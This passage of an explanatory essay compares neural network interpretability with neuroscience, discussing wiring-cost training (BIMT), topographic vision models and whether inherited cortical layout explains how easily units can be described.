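Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a processor is very different from a brain, and the three games they used are a small sample of what it can do. A more varied set of programs might have shown that the Donkey Kong transistor was not specific to that game, just as photographs led to a corrected label for AlexNet's conv2-113. Someone who knows what a logic gate or a register is can also explain much of the chip from its wiring. The experiment is good evidence that modularity is not enough for understanding, even with complete data, but it doesn't show that modules are useless to researchers who have the right concepts.

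### Networks with wiring costs

A more direct test gives artificial networks some of the structure that evolution gave the cortex. In a standard network, units have no meaningful position within a layer. Shuffling them, along with their connections, changes nothing about the network's behaviour. Brain-inspired modular training, or BIMT, assigns each unit a position and makes long connections expensive. In simplified form, training minimises

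prediction error + λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and λ sets the importance of the cost. The method also swaps units when this would shorten their connections. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, networks trained this way form compact, visible modules, which makes interpretation "as easy as looking at a picture".

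The penalty would probably help somewhat. If it cut each unit's inputs from ten to three, a unit in the fourth layer would have 81 paths to the pixels (3⁴) instead of 10,000. It can also discourage mixed units, because reading a feature from one unit incurs a smaller penalty than reading it from two, as in sparse coding. But both benefits come from having fewer connections, and an ordinary weight penalty that ignores distance could provide them too. The demonstrations also involved small networks and simple tasks, such as computing formulas and reading handwritten digits. A network with more features than units would still have to drop some features or let several share a unit.

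Larger networks can develop maps like those of the cortex. In *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex* (2024), Eshed Margalit and colleagues placed the units of each layer on a simulated sheet and rewarded nearby units for responding similarly. They also trained the network, without labels, to recognise different versions of the same photograph. An early layer developed orientation maps with pinwheels, and a late layer developed patches for categories such as faces.

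Zejin Lu and colleagues went further in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation and human visual behaviour* (2025). Their networks do not share weights across the image, but training encourages neighbouring units to have similar weights. The networks developed orientation maps and category regions, and their accuracy varied with an object's position in the image much as people's does. The design addresses part of Mineault's objection to convolutional networks, which apply the same filters everywhere.

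Both studies mainly compared the networks' maps, responses or behaviour with those of brains and people. They did not test whether people could describe single units more easily, nor did they rebuild a circuit from those units. A map does make a description of one unit more useful, because the unit's neighbours probably have similar preferences. This partly replaces the convenience of weight sharing. But that similarity is little help if nobody can describe what the units prefer. A fair test would be to train the same network with and without a wiring cost, match the two versions for accuracy, and repeat Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments on both.

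### Where functions lie and how they work

Evolved structure explains a good deal about where functions are located in the brain. It routes signals from the retina to the back of the head in every normal macaque, and the early organisation it provides leads face patches to form in similar places. Neuroscientists can never record from the same neuron in two animals, so they depend on this regularity to return to the same area and expect similar cells. In InceptionV1, nothing ties curve detectors to particular channel numbers, so anyone who retrained it from new random weights would have to search for them again.

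An inherited layout can't explain why edge detectors are the easiest units to understand, because InceptionV1 learned its Gabor filters by gradient descent rather than inheriting them. Evolution had some indirect influence, since the network's design drew on the cortex, but sparse coding produced similar filters without that design.

A layout also doesn't make deep neurons easy to explain. IT has face patches, body patches and a coarse map of objects in fairly predictable places, yet many of its neurons prefer images that nobody can name. Researchers have partly explained the car detector in Mixed4c, even though that layer has no such map.
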